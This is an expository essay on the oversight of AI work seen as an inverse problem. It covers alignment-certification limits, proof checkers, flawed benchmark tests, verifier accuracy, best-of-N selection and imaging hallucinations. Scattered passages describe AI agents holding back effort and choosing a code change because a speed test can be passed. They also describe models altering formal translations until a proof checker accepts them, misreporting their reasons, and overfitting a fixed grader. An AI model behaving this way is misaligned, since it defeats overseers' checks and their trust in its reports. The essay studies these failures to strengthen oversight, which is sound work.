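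The usual remedy is to run a trial or wait. The shop could show the new pages to half its visitors, chosen at random, and compare what the two groups spend. If it only compares sales before and after the change, a rise might be due to Christmas, and working out the cause is an inverse problem. Waiting rarely helps with questions about how the agent worked, because the evidence is more likely to disappear than to accumulate.

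Consequences are also weak evidence of intent. Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. A fall in sales wouldn't show that the agent had worked against the owner.

### Copying, effort and reasons

The remaining questions are about what produced the code. One is whether the agent copied it. As with plagiarism in stories, described earlier, an honest agent can't prove that it didn't copy.

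A simple model shows why effort is hard to judge. Suppose the quality of a piece of work equals the agent's ability multiplied by its effort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Work of quality 0.6 could come from an agent of ability 0.6 that tried its hardest, or from an agent of ability 1 that made 60% of the effort. Any ability in between would also fit. Work of quality 1 is possible only if ability and effort are both 1. Real ability and effort have no such scales, but unlike mediocre work, excellent work can still rule out the suspicion that the agent held back.

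Reasons are ambiguous because programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, as Naur (1985) observes in *Programming as Theory Building*. The agent could have sped up the shop's database instead of adding a cache, and any of three reasons for choosing the cache would lead to the same code. The agent may have had no permission to change the database, or it may have chosen a cache because caches are a common remedy. Or it may have noticed that the speed test loads the same page twice and times only the second visit, so a cache would almost certainly pass it.

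The overseer can use the log to narrow this down. If the server recorded the agent's commands and one was a failed attempt to open the database, the first reason becomes more likely. Reading such a record takes no inversion. But the agent's own comments are more of its output, so the overseer has to infer what produced them too. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent is wrong about why it did something roughly 10% of the time, and sounds very confident when it is wrong. Even so, several of the developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it went on to do.

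Better knowledge of how agents turn reasons into code would help, but it might not be enough, because an inverse problem can have more than one answer even when the forward map is completely known. Physicists can calculate a drum's frequencies from its shape. In 1966 the mathematician Mark Kac asked whether the shape could be recovered from the frequencies, and in 1992 Gordon, Webb and Wolpert found two differently shaped drums with the same frequencies. Waqar and colleagues use this case as a standard example of an inverse problem.

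### Agarwal's result on certifying alignment

Claims about all inputs and facts about the cause come together when somebody wants to certify that an AI system is aligned. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure for doing this can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** every system it certifies is aligned, within a stated tolerance.
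- **Generality:** it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
- **Tractability:** it finishes in polynomial time, relative to the size of the system.

Agarwal holds that a check can have any two of three properties together: soundness, generality and speed. An exhaustive check of a simple neural network can be sound and general, but may take exponentially long. A check of a network of fixed size over a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast. A score learned from human preferences is fast and applies to any system, but a misaligned system will sometimes pass.

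The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

1. Alignment depends only on the function a system computes, that is, on which output it gives for each input. Some systems are aligned and some aren't.
2. Two systems that compute the same function can differ in alignment.
3. The certificate has to cover an unlimited set of inputs.
4. The procedure can evaluate the system on only finitely many of them.

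The first two assumptions contradict each other. If alignment depends only on the function, two systems with the same function must be equally aligned. No definition of alignment can satisfy all four assumptions, so the theorem as stated applies to nothing. Agarwal supports the second assumption partly with agents trained on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin, but they behave differently from coin-seekers once the coin is moved, so they don't compute the same function.

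The impossibility result still holds, because Agarwal separately proves that a sound and general procedure can't be fast, which is enough to rule out having all three properties. This proof needs only the first and third assumptions, though for simple networks it also assumes that P and NP differ, since checking even simple properties of them is NP-complete. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and general procedure at any speed.

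The remaining limit therefore applies to claims about all inputs, and it doesn't depend on anything hidden behind the system's behaviour. Agarwal's argument that identical behaviour can conceal different goals concerns the cause of behaviour and needs the second assumption. An overseer who accepts that assumption has to give up the first, along with the idea that behaviour alone settles whether a system is aligned.

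The limit is also a worst case. Großmann lists it with several similar results and notes that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Gumbau Mezquita proves a related three-way limit. He accepts that a verifier may be able to check one fixed system at one moment, but shows that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will still hold after the system next changes itself. An overseer can also give up some generality by refusing some good work. For example, the shop could accept only caches simple enough to come with a proof.

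### Questions for any task

An overseer can sort most questions about a piece of work by asking:

- **Could the answer change if somebody else had produced exactly the same work?** If so, the question is about the cause, and the overseer may need evidence beyond the work itself.
- **Does the answer depend on wishes that nobody wrote down?** Then the overseer has to recover them from the user, preferably by asking.
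- **Does the claim have to hold for inputs that nobody has tried?** A proof would settle it, and a single failure would refute it.
- **Does the answer depend on events that haven't happened yet?** Then a trial will probably be more useful than a closer inspection.
- **Would unlimited computing time settle it?** If not, the overseer needs more information, and a faster checker won't help.

If the answer to each of the first four is no, the overseer's question is about a property of the output. Wei's five properties then give a rough idea of how easy the check will be.

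Some questions are hard to place, such as whether the cache fits the design of the shop's software. Fit seems to be a property of the output, because the answer wouldn't change if somebody else had written the same code. But Naur argues that simplicity and good structure make sense only in relation to the programmers' "theory" of a program, their understanding of how it relates to the world and why each part is as it is.

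One of Naur's examples is a team that wanted to extend another team's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The second team had the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from the first. In several major cases it still proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The original team spotted the problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Naur concludes that nobody can rebuild the theory of a program from its documentation alone. If that is right, an overseer who didn't build the shop's software has to infer its programmers' understanding from what they left behind, which is an inverse problem.

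The computer scientist Donald Knuth disagreed. Miller's *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* quotes him as writing that better documentation can convey everything needed to maintain and modify a program. If he is right, the overseer could compare the cache with the documented design, and the question would be about the output after all. One set of documents failed in Naur's example, but better ones might have worked. The example still shows that the same check can be quick for the people who designed a program and very hard for anybody else.

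## Checking the work itself through proofs, tests, facts and research judgement

### A counterexample that fits in one post

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (Monash Lens) describes how he found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5 and published it in a single social media post. The conjecture had been open since 1939 (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*), but checking the counterexample takes only some calculus and arithmetic.

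The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some have no inverse. Squaring, for example, turns both 2 and −2 into 4. Its slope, 2x, varies with x. If a polynomial in one variable has the same non-zero slope everywhere, its graph is a straight line, and no two inputs give the same output. With several variables, the counterpart of the slope is the Jacobian determinant, a number calculated from the rates at which each output changes with each input. Wherever it isn't zero, the map can be reversed within a small enough region around that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has a polynomial inverse.

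Alpöge's map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns these three:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A checker first multiplies out the determinant, and finds that every term cancels except the constant −2. The algebra covers every input at once.

The checker then needs two inputs with the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two components are again 0. The map therefore has no inverse, and the conjecture is false. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives this output, so recovering the input from the output is an inverse problem whose solution is not unique.

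Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao, on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), explains why a blind search would almost certainly have failed. The map has degree seven, so its determinant could contain terms of degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and here all of them except the constant have to be zero. That makes 1,329 equations, while three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust between them. (Tao's post has 1,299 and 120, but the argument is the same.)

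Within days, mathematicians had a geometric explanation that made the example look less miraculous. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The result is a cubic, which typically has three linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so three inputs lead to the same output. Tao needs several more steps to turn this into a map on three variables, and he still describes one of them as a miracle. The difficulty of finding an answer depends on what the searcher knows, but nobody needed this explanation to check Alpöge's map.

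### What a proof checker guarantees

Most mathematical results need a much longer argument, and people make mistakes when they check long arguments. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) uses a proof assistant called Isabelle to prove that the determinant is −2, that the three inputs share an output and that the map has no polynomial inverse.

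Anyone who trusts Isabelle can skip the algebra but still has to read the definitions. For example, Ramos and colleagues call a map invertible if some polynomial map undoes it and is undone by it, and the reader has to decide whether this is what the conjecture means. The definitions here are only a few lines long, and the entry includes a proof that its formal rules for derivatives agree with ordinary calculus.

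Checking that a formal theorem or statistical script matches a paper's claim is often harder than checking the theorem or script itself. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes the claim, the artefact and the verdict. The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as the theorem or script, and the verdict is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted". A sound proof assistant gives the right verdict on the artefact, but that verdict doesn't show whether the artefact, which an AI may have written, matches the claim.

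Eigner and colleagues cite several mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues documented. Some were in a Lean version of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Lean is another proof assistant). One formal estimate had m + 5 derivatives instead of m + 4. Lean also assigns the value 0 to the greatest lower bound of an empty set, so a quantity that doesn't exist can look as if it does. If a translator replaces "odd" with "prime", the new statement can still be valid Lean, so Lean reports no error.

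Training or prompting an AI only to get a proof accepted can make this worse, because the AI can keep revising its translation until Lean accepts it, even if that changes the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving ambiguities in a definition written in ordinary language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can always tell whether a translation is faithful. Like the halting result, this is about the worst case, and a mathematician can still compare a short definition with a well-known conjecture.

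But there may soon be too many results for mathematicians to compare by hand. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, with Lean versions for about 42% of the main results. Eigner and colleagues suggest fixing the wording of each claim before any tool runs, then translating the formal statement literally back into English. They also suggest changing one hypothesis at a time and rerunning the check. If the proof still passes without a hypothesis that ought to matter, something is wrong. Agreement among several AI systems that the translation is right is weak evidence, because they may all misread the claim in the same way.

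In their own trial, one ambiguous claim had two readings, one true and one false. Lean can't determine which one the author meant. Working out what the shop's owner wanted from a six-word request is difficult for the same reason, and in both cases the remedy is to ask the person.

### Tests that reject correct code

In software, tests play the role that proofs play in mathematics. In Eigner and colleagues' terms, the claim might be that a change fixes a reported bug, the artefact is the tests, and the verdict is "all tests passed".

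SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI companies long used to compare coding models. The model reads a description of the problem and submits a change, without seeing the tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three engineers reviewed each one to remove problems with unfair tests. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company went back to 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

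- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. They insisted on details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem's description.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. They covered work that the description didn't ask for. In one case the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.
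- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, and the rest may contain more.

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One problem's tests required a parameter that its description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning trace showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing a test like that is evidence of what was in the training data, but only weak evidence of programming ability.

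Tests also err in the other direction. METR found that maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed. Running a test suite takes minutes, but OpenAI needed a second large review to find out whether one was good, after the first had missed dozens of faults. When people compare the effort of checking and producing work, they often count only running the check. That is reasonable if thousands of submissions share one set of tests, but for a single piece of work, writing and auditing the tests may take more effort than the work itself.

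### Applying a standard and writing one

The people who wrote these tests could presumably have recognised a correct fix if shown one, but they had difficulty allowing in advance for every correct fix somebody might submit. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the same difficulty in language models.

In one experiment, researchers gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They asked the models to judge whether each word fit the rule, and separately to list all the words that did. They scored both tasks from 0 to 1, deducting for wrong inclusions and omissions. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, their scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so the larger models were still worse at listing than the smallest was at judging. The models did understand the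 rule, since they scored about 0.99 when asked to write a small program to apply it.

Code has no such short rule. Models that were good at judging whether programs were correct, with scores of 0.74 to 0.90, wrote test suites that accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. These suites enforced requirements that weren't in the specification, as do some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

Omissions are also harder to notice afterwards. A reviewer can see a wrong answer in an answer key and object to it, but to notice a missing correct answer, they have to think of it themselves, which the key's author failed to do. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models caught wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as omissions. Because reviewers mostly find things to remove, a review can make a standard stricter without making it more complete.

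These results are for models that answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 almost closed the gap on the word lists, but it didn't improve at writing test suites. Running each suite on a program known to be correct, and discarding the suite if it rejects that program, cut wrongful rejections from 58–92% to at most 5%, but only 5–39% of the suites survived. The researchers could save many more by replacing the expected outputs in the tests with those of a correct program. The corrected suites still caught 94% of wrong programs, so the models had apparently chosen good inputs to test but got the expected outputs wrong.

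Of course, this requires a correct program, and an overseer who already had one might not need the AI's.

### Models checking proofs and facts

Several studies have compared how well models check with how well they produce. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs for 80 recent mathematics competition problems. After removing unsuitable answers, the researchers had 200 proofs with 1,860 steps. Human experts, who had the official solutions, marked 58% of the steps correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong.

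Each model then checked its own proofs. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the model's solve rate (the share of steps it got right) with its verification rate (the share of steps on which its verdict agreed with the experts'). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, which the researchers took as a hopeful sign that verifiers needn't be as capable as generators.

The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a model's verification rate can equal its solve rate without any checking. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 steps right and then approves all 100. It agrees with the experts on 60 of them, so both rates are 60%. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

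A second score in the study avoids this problem by combining accuracy on correct steps with accuracy on incorrect ones, so a model that approves everything gets zero. On this score, GPT-5 reached 86 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 60 and GPT-4.1 only 25. The weakest verifiers approved nearly every step. Models that were better at solving hard problems tended to score higher, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed the errors in the stronger models' proofs. These models are now old, and their successors are much better at mathematics. But if the pattern holds, an overseer would probably struggle to supervise a system far more capable than themselves.

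Grading the study's proofs took people over 500 hours, or roughly two and a half hours per proof, including several rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each of its proofs in at most 15 minutes. This doesn't quite show a reversal of the generator-verifier gap, because the gap concerns acceptable work and many of the proofs were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, produced only 4 fully correct proofs out of 72. The comparison is also between people's time and a machine's. Still, an overseer checking such proofs by hand would quickly fall behind.

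Facts are simpler to study. *The Future of Facts* describes an experiment with 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The researchers trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. They asked each model to name the cure, and separately asked whether a given drug was the cure. In all the model families, the models learned to answer the yes-or-no question first. They also retained that ability better than the ability to name the cure after further training on unrelated facts.

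*The Future of Facts* then trained the models on a new cure. When asked for the cure, they named the new one and stopped naming the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they confirmed both. Nothing in the new training data had said that the old answer was now wrong. An overseer who asks such a model to confirm an outdated claim may well get a yes, even though the model would give the current answer to an open question. Asking both questions would expose the contradiction.

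The researchers saw a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither answer questions about obscure facts nor verify them. They could verify better-documented facts but not answer questions about them, and they could do both for the best-documented facts. In all these tests, the models verified facts from memory. The experiment didn't measure checking facts against a reliable source.

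Models can pick out good fiction, too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the best. Another model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, and did so more often when the first model had more stories to choose from.

Earlier research had suggested the opposite. In 2023 researchers coined the term "generative AI paradox" for cases where models produce work that they can't judge well. According to Chen and colleagues, the research that followed established that models can generate what they cannot discriminate. The two sets of findings needn't conflict, because they concern different models and tasks. Together they show that a model's ability to produce good work doesn't guarantee that it can check that work, or the reverse.

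### What it costs to select with an imperfect verifier

An imperfect verifier can still be useful. In a common method called best-of-N, the generator produces N candidates and the overseer keeps the one the verifier scores highest. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) calculates how much this helps in a simple case.

Let P be the verifier's score for a candidate and G its true quality. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that they jointly follow a bell curve with correlation ρ. A perfect verifier has ρ = 1, and a useless one has ρ = 0. We can then write

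G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is the part of the quality that the score doesn't capture. Z averages zero and is independent of P, so choosing the candidate with the highest P does nothing to Z on average. The expected quality of the chosen candidate is therefore

E[G of the chosen candidate] = ρ × E[highest of the N scores].

With 100 candidates, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation ρ between score and true quality is 0.5, the winner's true quality is only about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect verifier would do as well with six candidates. The overseer is also misled about the winner, because its score is about twice as far above the mean as its true quality.

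Reddy M and Karmakar show that, for very large N, an imperfect verifier needs about N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier given N. With ρ = 0.5, this is N⁴. They warn that the formula overestimates how many are needed when N is an ordinary size. For N = 6 and the same ρ, it gives 1,296, but the exact number is a little over 100.

In this model, adding candidates always helps, though slowly. Real verifiers can do worse, because they may miss the flaws in some bad candidates, and a larger search is more likely to find those candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with short programs made from six arithmetic operations. A program's true quality was the share of eight test cases it passed. An imperfect verifier judged programs only by surface features, such as which operations appeared next to each other.

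Average quality was 0.08 with one candidate and rose to 0.83 when the researchers ran the programs and chose the best of 2,048. With the imperfect verifier, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 by 2,048, even though the winning scores kept rising. In a larger set of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling. The correlation is also a poor guide outside the simple model. Some language models used as judges scored most answers badly, with a correlation of only about 0.12, but recognised the best answers well enough to achieve 74% of a perfect verifier's result with 32 candidates.

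In the program experiment, selection alone was enough to find the verifier's mistakes, even though no candidate was meant to deceive anybody. Training a model against a fixed verifier applies the same pressure for longer. When *Rubric Curriculum RL* trained a model to write stories against a fixed list of criteria, the model's score rose almost to the maximum, but its stories didn't consistently improve. A verifier that works well on a model's ordinary output may therefore fail once the model has learned to satisfy it.

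### Judging research proposals

The results so far suggest that checking finished work against a correct and complete standard usually takes less effort than producing it. For the Jacobian counterexample, the difference was enormous. But the studies of models mostly measured accuracy, not effort, and none of them shows that a weak verifier can reliably check a much stronger generator. Writing the standard can also be the hardest part, and experts have not agreed on one for research ideas.

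*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

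The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this is barely better than chance. The other models, including the later Kimi K3 and Opus 5, did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues compared the preferences with scores from other researchers and estimated that human experts would be right 77% of the time.

Low scores alone don't show that the question is ill-posed, meaning that it has no determinate answer, because they have several other possible causes. Some are faults in the models. Their preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, so at least part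 of its difficulty came from reasoning too briefly.

The researchers also judged the proposals hastily. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement worked out that they spent about ten minutes on each one, including discussion. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that they revised after discussion and held with strong confidence, and it rose further when the difference in scores was large.

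Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would fix both. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. Running the experiment might settle those disagreements. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. More information about a proposal wouldn't necessarily bring them to agree, so an overseer would first have to say whose priorities count.

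The test also measures agreement with researchers rather than the value of the research, because nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which project in each pair turned out better. A model could score 100% by sharing the researchers' mistakes, or score badly because its judgement was better than theirs. To show that the question itself is ill-posed, somebody would have to describe two situations that both fit everything the judges could know about a pair of proposals, with a different proposal being better in each.

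## Measuring how much an output leaves undetermined

Mathematicians also show that an inverse problem has more than one solution by describing two causes that fit the same data. They then measure how far apart two such causes can be, because this distance limits the accuracy of every method. They also measure how much working backwards from the data magnifies errors, which matters when only one cause fits the data exactly but very different causes fit almost as well.

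### The null space

In the four-cell scan described earlier, X-ray beams run across and down through a square of tissue. Suppose the top-left and bottom-right cells each become denser by 1, and the other two each become less dense by 1. Every row and column gains 1 and loses 1, so none of the readings change.

An idealised scanner is a linear forward map. Doubling all the densities doubles the readings, and if we add two patterns of tissue together, their readings add up too. The null space of a linear map A, which mathematicians also call its kernel, is the set of changes h that have no effect on the observation:

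Ah = 0.

If a cause u fits the data, then u + h fits equally well, because A(u + h) = Au + Ah = Au. For the four-cell scan, the null space consists of all multiples of the pattern above. For the equation x₁ + x₂ = 10, it consists of all multiples of (1, −1), because raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the sum.

If there are n unknowns and m readings, the null space has at least n − m independent directions. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow, so hospitals often speed it up by taking fewer readings. Suppose a scanner takes one reading for every eight values in a 320-by-320 image. With 102,400 unknowns and 12,800 readings, the image can change in at least 89,600 independent ways without affecting the data. The true number may be higher, because some readings may repeat information contained in others. The four-cell scan, for example, has as many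 readings as unknowns, but the two row totals have the same sum as the two column totals, so any three readings determine the fourth.

In the four-cell scan, the readings determine the total density of the top row, because no change in the null space affects it, but they don't determine the density of the row's left-hand cell.

The null space depends only on the measurement, not on anything else we know about the cause. For x₁ + x₂ = 10, it would allow x₁ to be −1,000, while the feasible set contains only pairs of nonnegative numbers. Nonlinear forward maps have feasible sets but no null space in this sense, so the size of the feasible set is a more general measure.

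### The half-diameter bound

The diameter of a feasible set is the greatest distance between any two causes in it. We can choose how to measure distance to suit the question. If we want to know x₁, the distance between two pairs is the difference between their first numbers, and the diameter is 10. If we only want the sum, the distance is the difference between their sums, and the diameter is 0. When the reading could be off by up to 1 in either direction, these diameters grow to 11 and 2.

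The diameter limits how accurate any estimate can be. Let c and c′ be two causes in the feasible set that are a distance D apart, where D is the diameter. Both could have produced the observation, so a method that uses only the observation has to give the same estimate, e, whichever of them is true. Going from c to c′ by way of e can't be shorter than going directly:

D = d(c, c′) ≤ d(c, e) + d(e, c′).

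The two errors on the right add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

For x₁, the best estimate is 5, which could be wrong by 5. Any other estimate could be wrong by more. Choosing the estimate at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases also add up to at least D.

Choosing any member of the feasible set guarantees the overseer an error of at most D, so the best possible worst-case error is between D/2 and D. *On the existence of optimal multi-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds of this kind for the largest diameter that any observation can leave, which it calls the kernel size.

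The exact figure depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose it contains only three causes, at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. The best estimate is the centre of the triangle, which is about 0.58 from each corner, more than the bound of 0.5. An overseer who has to name one of the three could be wrong by 1.

### Two nearly identical equations

A problem can have a single exact solution and still be very uncertain in practice. Suppose two measurements of two unknown numbers give

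x₁ + x₂ = 2

x₁ + 1.01x₂ = 2.01.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.01x₂ = 0.01, so the only solution is (1, 1). But if the second reading is 2.02 instead of 2.01, the subtraction gives 0.01x₂ = 0.02, and the solution is (0, 2). A change of 0.01 in one reading changes both unknowns by 1. On a graph, the two equations are almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one moves the crossing point a long way.

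The residuals don't help much. If we put (0, 2) into the original equations, the first is exact and the second gives 2.02, which is off by 0.01. If we put (1, 1) into the changed equations, the errors are the same size. With instruments that are accurate only to 0.01, each pair fits the other's data. A small residual therefore doesn't show that a proposed cause is correct, even when exact data would allow only one.

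We can also work out the feasible set. x₂ is 100 times the difference between the two readings. If each reading could be off by up to 0.01, the true difference is between −0.01 and 0.03, so x₂ is between −1 and 3. The diameter is 4, so any estimate of x₂ could be wrong by at least 2. An added assumption, such as a preference for small numbers, would pick out one pair, but that assumption doesn't come from the readings. The sum of the two unknowns is still known to within 0.01.

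Errors in the assumed forward map have a similar effect. Suppose the readings of 2 and 2.01 are perfect, but the second instrument really measures x₁ + 1.005x₂. Then 0.005x₂ = 0.01, and the true pair is (0, 2). Someone who believed the coefficient was 1.01 would confidently answer (1, 1), with a residual of zero.

### Singular values and the condition number

Singular values measure this sensitivity for any linear map. The map stretches or shrinks some changes in the cause more than others, and the singular values are the factors for a particular set of perpendicular directions. In the example, there are two:

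- A change along roughly (1, 1), where both numbers rise together, reaches the data multiplied by about 2.005.
- A change along roughly (1, −1), where one rises and the other falls, reaches the data multiplied by about 0.005.

Working backwards means dividing by the same factors. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies any error in that direction by about 200, so the difference between the unknowns is hard to recover even though their sum is easy.

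The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and here it is about 402. It is the largest factor by which a percentage error in the data can grow when solving for the cause. Raising 2.01 to 2.02 changed the data by about 0.35% of their overall size and the solution by 100%, so the error grew by a factor of about 284.

If the coefficient 1.01 were exactly 1, the second equation would measure the same sum as the first. The smaller singular value would be zero, and (1, −1) would belong to the null space. Instability is therefore close to non-uniqueness. Better instruments can help with an unstable problem because every change in the cause still has some effect on the observation, even if it is very small. They can't help when the solution is non-unique, because some changes have no effect to measure.

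### Running heat backwards

Some faint traces are beyond any realistic instrument. Suppose somebody heats a metal rod unevenly and then keeps both ends at 0 degrees. Heat flows from hotter parts to colder ones, and the temperature evens out. In suitable units, the heat equation describes the process:

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the temperature at position x and time t. For a rod of length π, we can write the starting temperature as a sum of waves, and a wave with k humps and dips shrinks by a factor of e^(−k²t). After a time of 0.1, a wave with one hump still has about 90% of its height. A wave with ten has shrunk by e^(−10), to less than a twenty-thousandth of its height.

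Predicting the later temperature is easy, because errors in the starting temperature shrink too. To recover the starting temperature from the later one, we have to enlarge each wave again, which also enlarges any error in its measured height. For the tenth wave, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so an error of 0.001 degrees becomes 22 degrees. For the twentieth wave, the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

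A better thermometer helps surprisingly little. If we can measure each wave to within 0.001 degrees, we can recover the first eight to within one degree. With a thermometer a thousand times as accurate, we can recover only the first eleven that closely.

The backward problem has at most one solution, so measurement error is the only source of ambiguity.

### Recovering two things that look almost the same

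*The Troublesome Kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2025; first version 2020) proves limits that apply to every method of reconstructing images, including neural networks that have learned what bodies look like. The kernel in the title is the null space.

One of the results concerns two objects that differ substantially but produce almost the same readings. They might be a brain with a small tumour and the same brain without it. Let D be the distance between the two objects and δ the distance between their readings, and suppose a method recovers each object with an error of at most η. Its two outputs must then be at least D − 2η apart, even though its inputs are only δ apart. The method therefore multiplies the difference between these inputs by at least

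(D − 2η) / δ.

For example, if D is 1, δ is 0.001 and η is 0.1, the factor is 800. A method that recovers both brains well must be unstable near them, so noise of only 0.001 in the readings could make the tumour appear or disappear.

A method can stay stable by recovering at least one of the two brains badly. If it is accurate for the brain with the tumour, it will also show a tumour when the readings come from the healthy brain. Gottschling and colleagues call this kind of false but realistic-looking detail a hallucination. The method could instead return an image halfway between the two, such as one with a faint smudge, and be moderately wrong about both.

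They also show that hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, are not rare events, and that standard training may encourage them, because it usually rewards a method for being accurate on every image in a collection, even if two of them produce almost the same scanner readings. Requiring the output to fit the readings doesn't solve the problem, since both images fit. But the theorem doesn't show that every scan has this problem. Somebody still has to find out whether a given scanner produces nearly the same readings for objects that a doctor needs to tell apart.

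### Measuring false details

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) attempt roughly this in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. They study programs whose images are realistic and fit the readings to within the noise. If such a program adds a false detail, the readings must be close to what they would be both with and without it. If the noise is always smaller than ε, the detail can change the readings by at most 2ε. The detail also can't be larger than the diameter of the feasible set.

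The half-diameter bound, by contrast, sets a minimum on the program's worst-case error. If the program returns one image for each set of readings, some possible true image fits the same readings but differs from the program's image by at least half the diameter. If that image is the true one, the program's image contains something false or omits something real. This holds however the program's makers train it. To lower the minimum, they need more informative readings or a good reason to rule out some of the possible images.

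Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter as follows:

1. Collect many realistic images and calculate the readings that each would produce.
2. Take a new set of readings and keep the images whose calculated readings match it to within the noise.
3. Find the two remaining images that are furthest apart. Half the distance between them is a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method.

The procedure can only underestimate the diameter, because the collection may lack the two images that are furthest apart. Finding two very different images that fit the readings proves that the readings are ambiguous, but they may still be ambiguous if no such pair turns up. The estimate approaches the true diameter as the collection grows, provided that the collection samples every kind of possible image.

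They first tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, using a neural network to restore detail to shrunken versions. No two pictures in the collection became identical when shrunk, so without noise the feasible sets had a diameter of zero. The network trained without noise produced no false digits in the first 100 test pictures. As noise increased, the largest diameter and the number of hallucinations both grew.

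Brain scans were harder. The researchers simulated MRI scans with an eightfold speed-up, using more than 16,500 images, but no two images gave readings similar enough for noise to explain the difference. They therefore made such pairs by taking a detail from one scan, removing the part of it that would affect the readings, and pasting the rest into another scan.

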